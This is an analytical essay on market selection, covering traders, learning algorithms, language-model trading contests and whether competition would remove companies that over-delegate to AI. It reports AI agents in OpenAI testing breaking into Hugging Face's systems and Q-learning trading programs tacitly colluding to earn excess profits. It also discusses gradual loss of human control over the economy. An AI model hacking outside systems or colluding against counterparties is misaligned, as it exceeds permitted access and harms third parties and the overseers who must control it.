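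Day traders are probably replaced much faster, and the newcomers are probably worse. Suppose newcomers' money replaces half of the money in day trading every year, and 95% of the new money belongs to people who will lose. Even with a growth gap of 60 points, inaccurate traders would hold about 70% of the money. This would explain how day traders as a group can lose so heavily every year without disappearing.

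The calculation treats entry as steady, although the evidence from Taiwan and Brazil suggests that it comes in waves. It also assumes that accurate and inaccurate traders leave at the same rate and that nobody learns. If a tenth of inaccurate traders correct their mistakes each year, their share settles near 8% instead of 46%, even with a growth gap of only 0.3 points. That is a lower share than an 8-point gap produces without learning. Modest improvements in how people learn could therefore improve prices more than heavy trading losses do.

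### Luck in a market with very many traders

Even if nobody replaces the traders who leave, the winners may not be those who understood the market best. *Market Selection in Large Economies... Its just a matter of Luck!* (Massari, 2014) compares two groups who bet repeatedly on something like a coin with an unknown bias. Skilled traders start with no view about the bias and learn from every toss by Bayes's rule. Each unskilled trader sticks to one belief about the chance of heads, but there are so many of them that every possible belief has some supporters, including the correct one.

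The unskilled trader whose belief happens to be right has an advantage over the skilled traders, who lose money while learning. Most other unskilled traders lose nearly everything. When everyone has logarithmic utility, these two effects balance and both groups survive. The skilled group takes over if risk aversion is above 1 and vanishes if it is below 1.

Risk aversion matters here because it affects saving. Most unskilled traders think prices are wrong and expect to profit from the errors. If their risk aversion is below 1, this expectation makes them save more than skilled traders do, so the lucky ones have more money invested when their belief proves right. If it is above 1, they spend more instead, like the optimists discussed earlier.

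Massari's approximation also implies that this kind of selection is extremely slow. After t tosses, the ratio of the skilled group's wealth to the unskilled group's is roughly proportional to

t^((1 − 1/γ)/2),

where γ is risk aversion. Suppose the groups are equally rich after 100 tosses. With a risk aversion of 0.5, the skilled group falls to 5% of the wealth after about 36,000 tosses. With a risk aversion of 2, the unskilled group falls to 5% after about 13 million. The more familiar luck of a good run of results, which can hide an error for decades, fades much sooner.

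Massari's finding that luck can beat correct beliefs depends on a particular meaning of "correct". Suppose someone draws a coin at random from a bag of coins with different biases. A trader with correct beliefs knows what is in the bag but has to learn which coin was drawn. Another trader knows nothing about the bag but happens to believe in the drawn coin's actual bias. If traders bet aggressively enough, the second trader's lucky guess is worth more than the first trader's knowledge, and nobody can identify the winner in advance.

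Prices can still become accurate. If the unskilled traders have logarithmic utility and their wealth is initially spread evenly over all possible beliefs, the price of heads after t tosses is

(number of heads + 1)/(t + 2).

For a fair coin, the price is typically off by about 5 cents after 100 tosses and by half a cent after 10,000. As in the earlier coin market, wealth has moved to the traders whose opinions fit the tosses so far, although no unskilled trader has learned anything.

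Bouchaud and Farmer point out that lucky traders also outgrow smart ones in their own model, but the price there never becomes accurate. Replacement helps explain the difference, because each generation of newcomers bets money on beliefs that earlier tosses had already shown to be wrong, and the process of losing it starts again.

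## Learning algorithms and language models as traders

Unlike most of the traders in the earlier models, a trading program can use the whole record of past results and adjust after every bet. Market selection still applies to it, because a program that learns slowly loses money to one that learns faster. The theorems in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* show how much the slower program loses in a market like the one for coin bets.

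### Regret

The theorems concern two kinds of program. A Bayesian learner starts with a weighted list of theories, updates the weights by Bayes's rule and divides its money according to the resulting forecast. A no-regret learner adjusts how it divides its money in response to what each bet paid, and needs no theories.

Regret compares a trader's wealth with what they would have if they had divided their money the same way every round, using the split that turned out to be best. It is the logarithm of the wealth from that split minus the logarithm of the trader's actual wealth. A no-regret learner's regret per round shrinks toward zero, whatever the market does.

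Suppose a fair coin lands heads 54 times in 100 tosses. In hindsight, the best fixed split was 54% on heads and 46% on tails. The accurate trader, who split evenly, has a regret of 0.32. The believer in 55% heads was luckier and has a regret of 0.02. Both regrets are measured against the same best split, so if the two traders started with equal wealth, the difference between their regrets is the logarithm of the ratio of their final wealth. The difference here is 0.30, so the believer in 55% heads has 1.35 times as much money as the accurate trader.

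This relation holds exactly after any number of rounds, so a trader that starts with 50% of a pair's combined wealth falls to 5% when its regret exceeds its rival's by 2.94.

Even a trader who knows the true odds has some regret, because the best choice in hindsight also reflects luck. For a coin, this regret levels off at an average of about 0.5. The regret of a trader with a fixed wrong belief grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while a good no-regret learner's grows only with the logarithm of that number. But a trader survives only if its regret stays within a fixed distance of every rival's, so even a learner with logarithmic regret vanishes if a rival's regret grows more slowly by a constant factor.

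### Which learner wins, and how fast

A Bayesian learner survives if one of the theories it considers is true. Its wealth always equals the combined wealth of a group of imaginary traders, one for each theory, who split its starting money in proportion to its initial weights. If the true theory had a quarter of the initial weight, the learner always has at least a quarter as much money as a trader who started equally rich and knew the truth from the start.

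A no-regret learner has no such floor. One standard method for betting on a coin bets a fraction (number of heads + 1)/(t + 2) of its wealth on heads after t tosses, the same formula that sets the price in Massari's market. Against a trader who knows the coin is fair, the learner's share of their combined wealth typically falls from 50% to 5% in about 900 tosses. The decline then slows, and the share reaches 0.5% only after about 100,000 tosses. The trader who believes the chance of heads is 55% falls to 0.5% in about 1,060 tosses.

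The outcome reverses if the Bayesian's list of theories doesn't include the true one. The Bayesian then settles on the closest wrong theory and keeps losing at a steady rate, so any no-regret learner eventually drives it out. But the Bayesian often settles quickly, which can give it a long early lead. The table shows how long a Bayesian that has settled on 55% heads typically stays ahead of three rivals when the coin is fair.

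| Rival | How the rival's regret grows | Bayesian typically ahead for | At one toss per trading day |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian with the truth among four equally weighted theories | Stops growing | At most 277 tosses | 1.1 years |
| No-regret learner using the method above | With the logarithm of the number of tosses | About 590 tosses | 2.3 years |
| Cruder no-regret learner | With the square root of the number of tosses | About 40,000 tosses | 159 years |

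The last row assumes that the cruder method does as badly as its guarantee allows, but it would probably do better in practice. Halving the Bayesian's error makes the lead last about four times as long against the first rival and 16 times as long against the third.

The Bayesian loses its lead to the second rival and falls to 5% of the wealth at around toss 1,250. Against an accurate trader, it would have fallen to 5% in 586 tosses. A mistaken trader therefore keeps its wealth longer when its rivals learn slowly, even if they will eventually be right.

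A simulation in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* shows the same pattern over a million rounds. One of two outcomes had a true chance of 70%. The Bayesian considered only 80%, 90% and 30% as possible values. The other trader considered 70%, 90% and 30%, and used a no-regret method called UCB, which favors the options that have performed best but keeps testing the others. For about half of the first 10,000 rounds, the Bayesian held half the wealth. By the second half of the run, the UCB learner held almost all the wealth almost all the time.

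An informed trader would have reduced this Bayesian to 5% in about 105 rounds. The UCB learner took far longer to do so because each time it tests by betting as if the chance were 30%, it loses an average of about 29% of its wealth relative to the correct bet.

In another simulation, one Bayesian considered three theories and another considered four, with the truth included in both sets. Both survived, and their starting weights imply that the one with three theories ends up with about 57% of the wealth and keeps it. A UCB learner competing with a Bayesian that had the same three theories, including the truth, was soon being driven out of the market.

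A Bayesian learner that randomly gives new evidence slightly too much or too little weight never settles on the truth and eventually vanishes from the market, even if these errors average out to zero. Bayesian learners can also lose heavily when the market changes. If a coin weighted 55% toward heads switches to 55% tails after 10,000 tosses, a Bayesian that has considered both possibilities from the start needs roughly another 10,000 tosses to favor tails.

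One remedy is to add a tiny amount to every theory's weight each round, so that none becomes negligible. The Bayesian in this example would then typically change its mind in fewer than 1,000 tosses. Another is to run a no-regret learner alongside the Bayesian and switch to it permanently if the Bayesian falls far enough behind. This method has a mathematical guarantee, but the threshold for switching is so high that a Bayesian stuck on 55% heads would, by a rough calculation, take more than two million tosses to reach it, and would have lost practically all its wealth long before then.

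### When every trader's list is wrong

Real markets are probably more complicated than any program's list of theories. Bottazzi, Giachini and Ottaviani (2023) study this case in *Market selection and learning under model misspecification*, using four kinds of learner. The first is an ordinary Bayesian. The second "underreacts", moving only part of the way from its old beliefs toward the Bayesian answer. The third averages its recent forecasts, and the fourth uses only the latest outcome.

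Underreaction can be an advantage here. Suppose a coin is fair, but every learner considers only two theories, that it lands heads 40% of the time or 60% of the time. The Bayesian, which follows the textbook rule for using evidence, keeps becoming nearly certain of one wrong theory or the other. A learner that reacts very slowly stays near the average of the two, which is the correct 50%. The Bayesian's share of the two learners' combined wealth typically falls from half to 5% in about 210 tosses.

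The slow learner's advantage can disappear if a different kind of process generates the results. Suppose the coin has a 60% chance of repeating its last result. The forgetful learner, with the same two theories, forecasts 52% heads after heads and 48% after tails. These forecasts are too close to 50% but on the correct side of it, and the forgetful learner reduces the slow one to 5% in about 410 tosses. With an ordinary fair coin, the slow learner would win, but it would need about 3,700 tosses.

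Bottazzi and colleagues conclude that one generally can't rank learning rules by their chances of survival without knowing which other learners are in the market and how their theories are wrong. Unless the true theory is among those a Bayesian learner in the market considers, adding or removing a single learner can change which learners survive and where prices settle.

Some rules survive whatever the truth is, but they work by imitating the most successful learners and require information about everyone in the market, which few real traders have.

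### Shared mistakes that make money

Market selection works against a mistake only if some rival avoids it. In *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulate markets in which several programs make the same mistake and all profit from it.

The study's trading programs receive information about an asset's value and decide how much to trade on it. Larger orders push the price closer to the true value, which leaves less profit for all of them. Each program uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. It keeps a running estimate of the profit from each action, usually repeats the best one, and sometimes tries others. Without communicating, the programs settle on smaller orders and earn higher profits than they would if they competed.

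This happens in two ways. When there is little random trading, the programs learn something like a threat. If the price shows that somebody traded aggressively, they all trade aggressively for a while, so being the first to do so is unprofitable.

When there is a lot of random trading, a learning bias moves the programs toward small orders. A program that tries a large order and has bad luck gives that action a low rating and stops using it, so the rating never recovers. If it has good luck, it repeats the action and soon learns the true payoff. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, and it hurts large orders most.

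To see why the bias is profitable, suppose two traders each earn, per share, 1 minus their combined orders. If each orders the competitive amount, 0.333, each earns 0.111. If both make the mistake of ordering too little, say 0.25, each earns 0.125, and the extra profit comes from the people they trade with. Selection would reward this mistake rather than remove it, because the two traders' wealth stays equal and neither eliminates the other.

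A third firm with a better program could disrupt this, at least when the profits come only from bias. In the example, if a trader who orders 0.375 replaces one of the timid traders, the newcomer earns 0.141 and the remaining timid trader earns 0.094. But a firm has little reason to look for a better program while its current one earns more than the competitive return. And if firms all buy similar software, the newcomer may have the same bias.

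### Language models trading with real money

Large language models do most of their learning before they start trading. The best-known test of how they trade is Alpha Arena, run by Nof1, a US startup. In the first round, described in Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders*, the company gave six leading models $10,000 each to trade futures on six cryptocurrencies. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices, technical indicators and the state of its account, and chose whether to buy, sell, hold or close a position. It received no news. It also had no record of its earlier decisions, so it could hardly learn from its mistakes.

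The round ran for 17 days, from October 18 to November 4, 2025, and models could borrow up to 20 times their deposit on a trade, according to Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026). Two models made money and four lost heavily. Together, the accounts lost about 28%.

A second round began on November 20 and lasted two weeks. Eight models traded tokens that track US technology stocks, each starting with $10,000 under each of four sets of rules. Six of the 32 accounts made a profit, and the combined $320,000 shrank by about a third (ThinkAdvisor, 2026). The balances in the table come from Aigazine, which recorded them shortly after the round ended.

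| Model family | Return in the crypto round | What $10,000 became in the stock round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | +22% | $5,953 |
| DeepSeek | +5% | $5,940 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | −31% | – |
| Grok (xAI) | −45% | $11,139 |
| Gemini (Google) | −57% | – |
| GPT (OpenAI) | −63% | $8,912 |

The rankings changed in the stock round. Qwen and DeepSeek, the two winners of the crypto round, lost about 40%, and only Grok made money overall, as 80eight's *AI trading engines keep up their losing streak* (2026) also notes. Grok and GPT were newer versions by then, but Qwen and DeepSeek were not, so an upgrade can't explain their reversal.

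The results of the first round are slightly uncertain. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports balances posted by Nof1's founder that show a 42% loss for Claude and a 58% loss for Grok. These figures agree with other reports on the two winners and on GPT's last place.

### Losses from leverage and fees

Nof1 described one trade by Claude that shows how much risk the models took. On October 19, Claude had about $10,300 and bought $67,000 of bitcoin. The price rose by less than 3% over the next 16 hours, and Claude made about $1,800, or 18% of its account. Shortly before it sold, it held coins worth 7.4 times its wealth, so it would have lost all its money if the price had suddenly fallen 14%.

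With this much leverage, a trader typically loses money even if its forecasts are no worse than chance. Suppose the coins have a volatility of 60% a year and an average return of zero. Holding 7.4 times one's wealth in them for 17 days typically loses 37%, because volatility lowers compound growth. This is between the two figures for Claude's loss, though Claude's positions kept changing and some of its bets went wrong.

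By the overleverage formula, even a trader with a Sharpe ratio of 1, far above the stock market's, should hold only about 1.7 times its wealth in such coins. If it holds 7.4 times its wealth, its elimination time is six months. Some of the other models may have taken more risk. Datawallet's *Alpha Arena (Nof1 AI) Explained* reports leverage of 16.7 for Qwen and 12.9 for DeepSeek on October 31, although such figures can describe leverage on single trades rather than on the whole account.

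Fees had a smaller but substantial effect on returns. Gemini paid $1,331 in fees on 238 completed trades, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. That was roughly a quarter of its loss. Qwen completed only 43 trades but paid $1,654 because they were so large. Without fees, it would have earned about 39%.

The gap in activity was wider in the stock round. Grok made 158 trades and gained 35% in its best account, where it had information on its rivals' performance. Qwen made 1,418 trades under the same rules. If each trade had been the size of the whole account and carried a 0.05% fee, fees alone would have taken about half of Qwen's money and 8% of Grok's.

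Some of these problems came from the instructions. In early trial runs, the models traded so often that fees dominated the results. Nof1 then asked for fewer, larger positions, which reduced fees, and introduced leverage, which magnifies losses. Small changes in wording also had large effects. Several models read price lists backward when the newest price came first, even with a note explaining the order. Reversing the lists fixed the error immediately, whereas the market would have taken much longer to eliminate the models that made it.

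Outside money can also allow models to keep trading at a loss, as salaries allow day traders to. Sina reports that Nof1 raised $15 million in May 2026. That is more than a hundred times what its models had lost in both rounds.

### What a contest of a few weeks can show

The table uses the luck formula from the one-stock model to compare an accurate trader with several rivals, each of whom wrongly expects a different Sharpe ratio from betting on their errors.

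| Sharpe ratio wrongly expected | Elimination time | Inaccurate trader ahead after 17 days | After six weeks | After one year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 24 years | 48% | 47% | 40% |
| 1 | 5.9 years | 46% | 43% | 31% |
| 2 | 1.5 years | 41% | 37% | 16% |
| 4 | 4.4 months | 33% | 25% | 2% |

Seventeen days of results therefore provide almost no evidence about which of two models forecasts better, unless one is terrible. Nof1 defends leverage partly because it speeds up feedback, but leverage multiplies skill and luck equally, so it makes the results larger without making them more informative about forecasting. It does reveal overleveraged traders sooner, though not reliably. The trader holding positions worth 7.4 times its wealth would be ahead of a growth-optimal rival in about 35% of 17-day contests.

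Contests with several entrants add another problem, because one of them will come first even if none has any skill. By October 27, Qwen and DeepSeek had more than doubled their money. In *Zero alpha*, Ross (2025) simulated random trades in the same coins with similar leverage, and about one run in ten did as well as the best model had by that date. Among six independent random traders, at least one would do that well nearly half the time. Within days, the market turned and most of the gains disappeared.

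Losses shared by most models are better evidence than the models' rankings. ThinkAdvisor cites the blog Flat Circle's comparison of 11 trading contests. Every contest had at least one profitable model, as luck alone would usually produce, but the median model made money in only two. This suggests that models tended to lose money through trading costs and excessive risk, though contests held in the same months aren't fully independent.

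Two tests from 2026 lasted longer. In one, ten models traded currencies at live prices for six weeks starting in April, each with $100,000 and the same leverage. Qwen gained nearly 10%, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). Six weeks is still short, and among ten traders with no skill whose results were independent, at least one would almost certainly finish with a profit.

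In *KellyBench*, Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026) had models bet on a simulated replay of the 2023–24 English Premier League soccer season. The models were told to maximize the long-run growth of their money, which is what market selection rewards. Ars Technica's *AI models are terrible at betting on soccer* (2026) reports that the test covered eight leading systems and that models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic lost money over the season. A season has 380 matches, which gives many more separate tests than a few weeks of holding similar cryptocurrencies. Even so, after 380 tosses of a fair coin, there is about a 17% chance that a trader who believes heads comes up 55% of the time would still be ahead of one who knows the coin is fair.

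Language models can forecast well and still trade poorly. In a benchmark run by the investment firm Intelligent Alpha, ChatGPT correctly predicted the direction of company earnings estimates 68% of the time in the last quarter of 2025. Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, says models are good at research but mistime trades, choose the wrong position sizes and trade too often.

Public contests may also miss the best programs. ThinkAdvisor quotes Alexander Izydorczyk, a former head of data science at the hedge fund Coatue, who expects that when trading by language models starts to work, "you will not hear about it for a while." A firm with a profitable program has a strong reason to trade its own money quietly, so the public would see its gains mostly as other traders' losses.

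## Could selection work within the few years of a fast AI transition?

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) worry in *Gradual Disempowerment* that competition will push companies to hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems. They expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investments, suppliers and markets, so companies that insist on strict human oversight would fall behind. Investors would also prefer companies that can expand by copying software instead of training people. People could lose control of the economy in this way without any AI system trying to take it.

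Markets may also eliminate companies that make the opposite mistake of trusting AI systems too much. These over-delegators give AI systems more control than is good for their own long-run growth, much as an overleveraged trader takes too much risk. On this argument, they will sooner or later suffer disasters, and more careful companies will replace them. That could be true in the long run but still not help if the disasters come after companies have already given up control.

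The worry and the reply both rely on market selection, but only the reply needs it to work within a few years. If delegating to AI made companies grow five percentage points a year faster, careful companies would still take 59 years to fall from half of an industry to 5%. This slow pace does little to weaken Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because their scenario is gradual and companies can adopt AI without anyone going bankrupt.

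### How much time there is

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measure AI progress for METR, an organization that tests AI systems. They rate tasks, mostly in software, by how long they take a skilled person. The length of task that the best models complete with a 50% success rate is doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, it grows about tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three.

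METR's time horizon trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. This changed the doubling time by less than 10%, although a systematic error in the human times could make the task lengths wrong by a factor of 2.3.

The AI Futures Project's forecasts leave very little time for selection to work. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. This milestone is an extreme form of delegation, since they define it as roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers and rely on AI than employ the world's best researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance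 that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Their largest reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Outsiders can't easily check this estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

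Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that benchmark tasks are much tidier than real work. Extrapolations from benchmarks implied that on September 1, 2026, models could complete 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. OpenAI's central estimate for its own research work was about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The discrepancy is serious, but the comparison leaves out Anthropic, the company on which the fast forecast mainly rests, because it has not published comparable data.

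Models also still lag on work that requires judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

Others expect a much slower transition. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change how people live. Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote it, defended that view again in July but made an exception for some future discontinuity, such as AI systems that build better AI systems (Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*). The economist John Quiggin joked in October that superhuman AI is 20 years away, like fusion power (Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*).

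Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that forecasters, AI researchers and the public had mostly underestimated AI progress. This is some reason to take the fast forecasts seriously. But companies may take much longer to reorganize around AI than AI takes to improve.

### The growth gap that selection would need

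The required gaps and failure rates below are original calculations. They apply the formula for how long it takes to eliminate traders to companies, with size in place of wealth. Careful companies and over-delegators each start with half of an industry.

| Time available | Gap needed to cut over-delegators from 50% to 5% | Gap needed to cut them from 50% to 25% | Share of remaining over-delegators that must fail each year to remove 90% |
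| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 year | 294 points | 110 points | 90% |
| 3 years | 98 points | 37 points | 54% |
| 5 years | 59 points | 22 points | 37% |
| 10 years | 29 points | 11 points | 21% |
| 20 years | 15 points | 5 points | 11% |

With a gap of 59 points, the size of careful companies relative to over-delegators rises by 80% a year. If the careful companies grow by 20% a year, the over-delegators must shrink by a third a year for five years. To complete the same shift within three years, they would have to shrink by 55% a year.

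Few of the traders described so far lose ground at anything like that speed.

| Trader | Growth gap | Share left after five years, starting from 50% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investor with a one-point error about a stock with 13% volatility | 0.3 points | 49.6% |
| Average US household at a discount broker | 1.3 points | 48% |
| Most active fifth of those households | 5.7 points | 43% |
| Trader at twice the growth-optimal position | 8 points | 40% |
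| Investor with 20% errors about many stocks | 12 points | 35% |
| Trader at three times the growth-optimal position | 32 points | 17% |
| Day trader in Taiwan who trades a sum equal to their whole wealth every day | 60 points | 5% |
| Archegos, if all its positions pointed the same way | 92 points | 1% |

Only the last two would disappear within five years, and both repeatedly risked everything they had. An over-delegator would have to be about as reckless to disappear that fast. Even disappearing within 20 years would require a gap of 15 points, which is more than any ordinary group of investors in the table loses.

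### Where companies differ from traders

Companies can grow and shrink much faster than most investors' wealth does. *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B* (Blake, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put the company's annualized growth at 70%. Against a rival that didn't grow, that would mean a gap of 53 points and an elimination time of 5.5 years. So selection between companies in a booming industry could plausibly work within the time available.

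But fast selection rewards whatever makes customers buy. If a company releases better products sooner by cutting back on human oversight, fast selection will favor it until something goes wrong. The speed of competition in AI could help companies that delegate too much to AI more than it hurts them.

A careful company also can't bet directly against a careless one. In the coin market, every dollar the inaccurate trader loses goes to the accurate one. A careless company's accident may just destroy property, and it may frighten customers away from careful companies too. Some customers will switch to safer rivals, but no contract guarantees this.

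The traders in most of the models never revise their beliefs, but a company can fire its managers, restore human approval for risky decisions or switch off a system. The rate at which companies fail is therefore a poor measure of how quickly a bad practice disappears. If 37% of the companies that delegate too much reformed each year, the practice would decline as quickly as if 37% of them went bankrupt.

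### If disasters do the work

To remove 90% of over-delegators in five years, 37% of those remaining would have to fail each year, a continuous ruin rate of about 46% a year. The overleveraged strategy discussed earlier had a yearly risk of only 2%. If a practice ruined more than a third of its users every year, most companies would probably see the danger and abandon it before going bankrupt.

For selection to work against companies that delegate too much, the harm from disasters also has to outweigh the benefits of delegating. Suppose delegation adds 10 percentage points a year to a company's growth but carries a 5% chance of ruin each year. About one in five of the companies that over-delegate would fail within five years, and all of them would fail eventually. As a group, however, they would still grow five points a year faster than careful companies, because the survivors' extra growth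 would more than make up for the failures.

If the ruin rate is 15% instead, the group as a whole grows five percentage points a year more slowly than the rest of the industry. More than half of the over-delegators go bankrupt within five years, but the survivors grow so much that the group's share of the industry falls only from 50% to 44%.

This calculation assumes that the assets of failed companies disappear from the group. If other over-delegators buy those assets, its share falls even less.

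### What could speed selection up

An AI system can make thousands of decisions a day, so ordinary mistakes may show up quickly. The bettor who believed the coin landed heads 55% of the time lasted 586 bets. A lender that let an AI system decide on 1,000 separate loans a day would pass that number on the first day, although it would learn the results only as borrowers repaid or defaulted. Errors of this kind are also the easiest to fix, so the lender would probably correct them long before they ruined it.

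Very rare failures are harder to find. If one decision in 100 million causes a disaster, a company that makes 1,000 decisions a day will have a disaster about every 270 years on average, and a company that makes a million a day will have one about every 100 days. Heavy use of AI could therefore make disasters happen sooner, but only if each decision is a separate test, since repeating the same safe task a million times would reveal very little.

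Outsiders can also act faster than losses accumulate. Archegos collapsed within five days, largely because its lenders refused to wait. Customers could similarly leave over-delegators. If over-delegators lost a fifth of their business to careful rivals every year, the gap would be about 22 points, enough to reduce their share of the industry from half to a quarter in five years.

Insurers have an advantage over individual companies because they can compare many companies at once. Suppose that over-delegators suffer disasters at a rate of 5% a year and careful companies at a rate of 1%. Establishing the difference at odds of 19 to 1 would typically take 73 years of records from one over-delegator, or about nine months of records from a hundred independent ones.

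An insurer could then charge over-delegators for the risk before a disaster happens. But the higher price wouldn't drive them out quickly. If a disaster destroys the whole company, fair premiums would cost an over-delegator about 5% of its value a year and a careful company about 1%. The four-point gap implies an elimination time of over 70 years. Insurance would work mainly by giving companies a reason to delegate less, and only if the extra growth from delegating was worth less than the extra premium.

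A regulator can act on the same evidence without waiting for prices to change companies' behavior. It can require human approval for dangerous decisions at every company at once, including those that would have paid the higher premium.

Companies may also copy the survivors of a disaster, which could change an industry within months. Before the disaster, however, copying spreads over-delegation. If 5% of over-delegators are ruined each year, about 95% survive any given year, and all of those appear to be doing better than their careful rivals. A company that copies last year's most successful competitors will usually copy an over-delegator.

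### What could slow selection down

Companies that use copies of the same AI model may all make the same mistake, which makes their records less informative. If the correlation between companies' failures is 0.25, a hundred companies provide only about as much evidence as four independent ones, by the formula for correlated stocks. The insurer would then need roughly 19 years instead of nine months. A shared fault could also ruin many companies at once, perhaps including careful ones that use the same model for smaller tasks.

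AI companies also replace their models quickly. If a hundred independent companies use a system for six months before replacing it, they produce 50 company-years of records, fewer than the 73 needed in the insurance example. After an accident, a company can argue that its new system no longer has the fault, which will sometimes be true, but nobody will have had time to check.

The finance professor Andrew Lo argues in *To Become a Better Investor, Think Like Darwin* (Nautilus, 2017) that selection makes markets efficient when the environment is stable and selection has a long time to operate. A fast AI transition would disrupt the environment and give selection only a few years.

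Some dangerous practices don't affect profits for years, as was the case with Knight Capital's old code. Managers who look only at financial results would see the savings from removing human checks but not the risk.

The cost of an accident may also fall on other people. Suppose that delegation adds five points a year to a company's growth but brings a 10% chance each year of an accident that would cost the company half its value if it paid for all the damage. Accidents then lower its average growth by 6.9 points, so careful companies outgrow it by 1.9 points a year. If outsiders bear half of the damage, accidents lower its growth by only 2.9 points and it outgrows the careful companies by 2.1, so selection favors delegation even though it is just as dangerous.

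New investment can sustain over-delegators even when selection is very strong. If newcomers' money replaces 30% of an industry's capital each year and half of that money goes to over-delegators, the earlier replacement formula implies that they keep about 19% of the industry indefinitely, even with a gap of 59 points.

The most basic difficulty is that the harm Kulveit and colleagues fear may not hurt the companies that cause it. They describe an economy that grows quickly while people gradually lose their wages, their bargaining power and their influence over what it produces. A company could hand nearly all control to AI, never have an accident and make its owners rich. This would harm society but not the company, so faster selection would only spread the practice sooner.

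A serious accident might still help even if the company responsible survived, because it could alarm voters or lawmakers and so interrupt progress in AI. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that those scenarios assume uninterrupted progress.

### The bankruptcy of Character.AI

Character.AI runs chatbots that play friends, fictional characters and romantic partners. In 2024, a 14-year-old user died by suicide after a mental breakdown closely tied to a relationship with one of the chatbots (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). In 2026, the company settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers. It filed for bankruptcy on October 12 (Character.AI, 2026, *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*).

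Character.AI's owners appear to have lost a great deal quickly. AiSeek's *Character.AI Enters Bankruptcy Sale Process* (2026) reports that Google paid $2.7 billion in 2024 to license the company's technology. In December 2026, the winning bids for its assets totaled just over $52 million. If both figures roughly measured the company's value, it fell by well over 100 points a year, fast enough to eliminate a company within three years. The comparison is crude because a license fee is not a valuation, and it's unclear how much of the decline resulted from the lawsuits.

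But the product has a buyer. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company says that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm created for the purchase, bid over $32 million for the platform, its brand and its AI models. Disney bid the other $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the technology. Existing users are to keep their accounts and chat histories. A court still has to approve the sales, and a hearing is scheduled for December 7 and 8.

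Investors evidently still saw value in the platform. Smirks and Pangs had first offered $10 million, and another bidder was ready to buy if its purchase fell through. The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026) puts the number of user accounts at 21 million, so the winning bid was about $1.50 per account. Buyers in bankruptcy sales also usually don't take on most of the old debts, so the new owner could run the platform more cheaply than the company that built it.

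The buyer will not get the accounts of users under 18. State officials probably did more to bring about this change than the owners' losses did. Dupré reports that 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale, saying that 2.1 million of the accounts belonged to minors.

Character.AI shows that a company can collapse within a few years while its technology stays in use. It is an imperfect test of the reply about over-delegators, because the lawsuits concerned what its chatbots did to users, and nobody has shown that it failed by letting AI run the company.

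### What the July incident cost OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power, and OpenAI had not agreed by July 27 (Constantin 2026, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*). Blake reports that OpenAI's revenue was about $10 billion in the third quarter, so paying in full would have cost it less than one day's revenue.

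A public interest law group sued OpenAI in September (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again, and OpenAI calls the suit meritless (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). An order restricting how the company tests its agents could cost it much more than Hugging Face's demand.

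Customers did not leave in large numbers, at least at first. Third-quarter revenue rose by roughly 50%, even though the incident happened in the first month of the quarter. But at the end of November, revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, unchanged from two months earlier, and the company's quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its internal projections. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) gives no cause.

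Investors also became more cautious. At the start of October, OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a $1.4 trillion valuation (Dina 2026, *OpenAI valuation could reach $1.4tn in a $30bn bridge round*). By November 7, it had raised $11 billion at $1.25 trillion (Ehsan 2026, *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation*). In early December, it was still trying to complete a smaller $20 billion round (Pritchard 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*).

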